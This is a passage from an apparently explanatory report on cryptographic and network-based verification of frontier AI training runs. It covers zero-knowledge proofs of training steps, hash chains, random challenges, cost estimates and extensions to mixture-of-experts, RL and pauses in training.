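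2. **A proof at initialization.** The reviewer picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves, without revealing the model, that it followed the description. The new weights become the first link in the chain of hashes.
3. **Network observations.** A device that the reviewer owns copies and hashes the messages that servers exchange during training.
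4. **Hashes during the run.** At every step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results for each layer and add them to the chain.
5. **Challenges.** The reviewer picks steps and individual results to check. The developer loads the stored weights, reruns those parts, and proves that the results match the hashes from the chips and, where they crossed the network, the hashes from the reviewer's device.

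The network device matters because the developer produces all the other hashes itself and could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. With the device, the invented numbers would also have to match the actual network traffic.

The reviewer must not be able to influence the run, and the developer must not learn in advance which steps the reviewer will choose. Before training, the reviewer therefore commits to a secret random number that determines all of these choices, and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain.

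Most of the saving comes from how the design checks matrix multiplications. A standard shortcut tests whether A × B = C by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which is much faster than repeating the multiplication. The test assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding on real chips makes even correct results fail. The reviewer would instead pick 4,605 random entries of C, and the developer would prove that those entries are correct under the chips' own rounding. If at least 1% of the entries in C were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10^-20, by the sampling formula given earlier.

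With sampling, proving a full step of the reference model requires about 2.6 × 10^13 equations, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate would take seven hours on 1,024 chips. Without sampling, it would require about 5.5 × 10^18 equations and take around 170 years on the same chips.

### The estimates, and what still has to work

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a run like the reference run. Most of that would go toward making the calculations exactly repeatable, and hashing would account for 0.5 to 1.5%. They also price a set of challenges for a 100,000-step run. These range from 10,000 checks of single operations, at about $12 each, to ten proofs of full steps, at about $14,000 each. The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million run.

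The factor of 500,000 is for proving the whole training calculation, while the 2 to 10% covers only keeping a record and proving a tiny part of it. The gap between them therefore doesn't mean that proofs have become that much faster. Proving every step of the second half of the reference run, even with sampled entries, would cost about $7 billion at $14,000 per step.

They expect a working prototype within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips. That timeline depends on solving 13 open problems, and they call the proof of backpropagation the riskiest. Backpropagation is the part of a training step that works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change. Nobody has yet proved it in zero knowledge for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and if such a proof is impossible, the protocol would need a new design.

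Matching network messages to the model's numbers is also unsolved. The software that moves data between chips splits it in ways that depend on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums that don't match any value in the record. The proof speeds are assumed, and nobody has measured them on this task.

Faulty chips could cause false alarms. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a run of this size. If half of them fell in the second half of the run, 1,000 sampled steps would include up to about one error. An honest developer would fail the challenge on that step. A dishonest developer could try to pass off a deliberate change as a chip error.

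Other assessments also consider the technique to be at an early stage. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature. *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it reviewed sells zero-knowledge proofs even of inference, which is easier to prove than training.

### Lineage records for expert models, RL and several sites

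| | *Training Witnesses* | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models | Tests used only dense models | Outside the basic design |
| RL | Not tested; could record the updates but not where the attempts came from | Outside the basic design |
| Several data centres | Tests used at most two chips | Outside the basic design |
| Frontier size | Largest test 1/200 the size of the reference model | Costs estimated for the reference model; repeatability measured at 7 billion weights |

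A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token. The weights used depend on the text, so a fixed description of a training step can't specify exactly what the chips should calculate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add a hash of every routing decision to the chain, a proof that the router picked its highest-scoring experts, and a fixed rule for ties. Traffic between servers would also vary with the routing, which makes it harder to match with the record. The computation needed for a proof would depend mainly on the weights in use, so checking a trillion-weight model of this kind would take much less computation than checking a dense model of the same size.

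The prototype in *Training Witnesses* replays a whole update, so it may not need a special rule for routing. It is not yet known whether replaying an update of a large mixture-of-experts model gives exactly the same result when thousands of chips share the work.

For RL, the record has to cover where the training data came from as well as what the updates did with them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the additions:

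- the random seed for each attempt, so that the same weights produce the same text again;
- a check that each stored attempt is what the recorded weights produce from that seed;
- the identity of any older, frozen model that the training uses for comparison;
- the scoring program or, if another model gives the scores, a record of that model's own training.

They suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers. Tasks that involve web pages or outside services would be harder, because a page may change before the replay, so the developer would have to log every outside reply as data.

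The seeds could also help detect attempts that the developer secretly stores up during a hold. If the agreement required all seeds after the restart to depend on a random number that the reviewer issues that day, attempts from the hold would have the wrong seeds and fail the check. This would require exactly repeatable inference, and it wouldn't stop the developer from using the stored attempts to train a separate copy.

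Training across several data centres is harder to verify because the reviewer's devices have to monitor every link between servers, and different companies or governments may control parts of the route between two sites. Even inside one building, the devices in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design can't monitor the links between the eight chips of a single server.

### From one hold to the next

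With a prototype like the one in *Training Witnesses*, the developer would save a checkpoint at the final update so that the signed record of the run ended with a full hash of the weights. A machine that both sides control could then recalculate that hash from the checkpoint file. If the developer had substituted a weaker model, the check would fail because that model's hash wouldn't appear in the record.

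At the restart, the reviewer would issue a fresh random number and the program would begin a new record from the approved state. The reviewer can link the weights to the old record by their hash, but can't do the same for the optimizer state. Its fingerprint uses secret random numbers that the program discards after each update, so nobody could recalculate it later. The reviewer would therefore need the separate commitment to the optimizer state from the day the run stopped.

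The rules would also have to allow for interruptions. Liu and Sharma let the verifier reject any run that the trainer aborts, because a trainer could otherwise crash the job whenever a replay was about to expose a forgery and then try again. The reference cluster would have about 290 interruptions in 34 days, so a reviewer can't reject the run at every one. The developer could send each entry to the reviewer as the program writes it, and start every new record from a checkpoint in an earlier record. Only 1% of updates are replayed, so accidental crashes should rarely happen during a replay, and a dozen crashes during replays would need an explanation.

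The record, like a replayed segment, doesn't prove when the chips did the work. The reviewer would still have to set a new data order at the restart to rule out updates that hidden chips calculated during the hold.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could deal with that problem. If the developer repeated the initialization proof at the restart, starting from the approved weights, the first step would train on examples that the reviewer had just picked. Every later set of weights would depend on that step, so nobody could have calculated them during the hold. The proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, or 25 minutes on the whole cluster. The commitment would have to include the optimizer state, because a resumed run, unlike a new one, doesn't begin with empty averages.

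The developer could also commit to a maximum number of steps, and each proof would show that the running total was still below it. For a hold, the limit could be the next agreed stopping point, and the reviewer would raise it after each approval. Servers exchange results at every step, so the network devices would provide a rougher check on the step count. More exchanges than recorded steps would reveal extra training on the declared cluster, and there should be no exchanges during the hold.

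At the next hold, the reviewer would sign the end of the chain, reveal the secret number and send the challenges. By then the developer may have deleted the data it needs to answer them, because the design keeps the weights for only the last 100 steps, which take up 81 TB and cover ten minutes of the reference run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe a version with short windows, each with its own secret number and a deadline for proofs that falls before the developer deletes the data. A missing answer counts as a failure, and the reviewer doesn't draw another sample to replace it.

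Random challenges, like random replay, would probably miss a single forged step. If the reviewer challenged 1,000 of the 490,000 steps in the second half of the run, the chance of including the forged one would be about 0.2%. A cheaper check might fill the gap. For every step, the developer could prove only that the new weights equal the old ones plus the change given by the optimizer rule. This skips the compute-heavy matrix multiplications, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe such challenges as almost free compared with the $12 ones.

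With the usual settings, Adam can move a weight by only about three times the learning rate in one step. To replace the whole model, a developer would therefore have to forge gradients over many steps, which would give the random challenges more forged steps to detect. This use of the challenges goes beyond the published design, and the overhead of applying it to every step of a frontier run is unknown.
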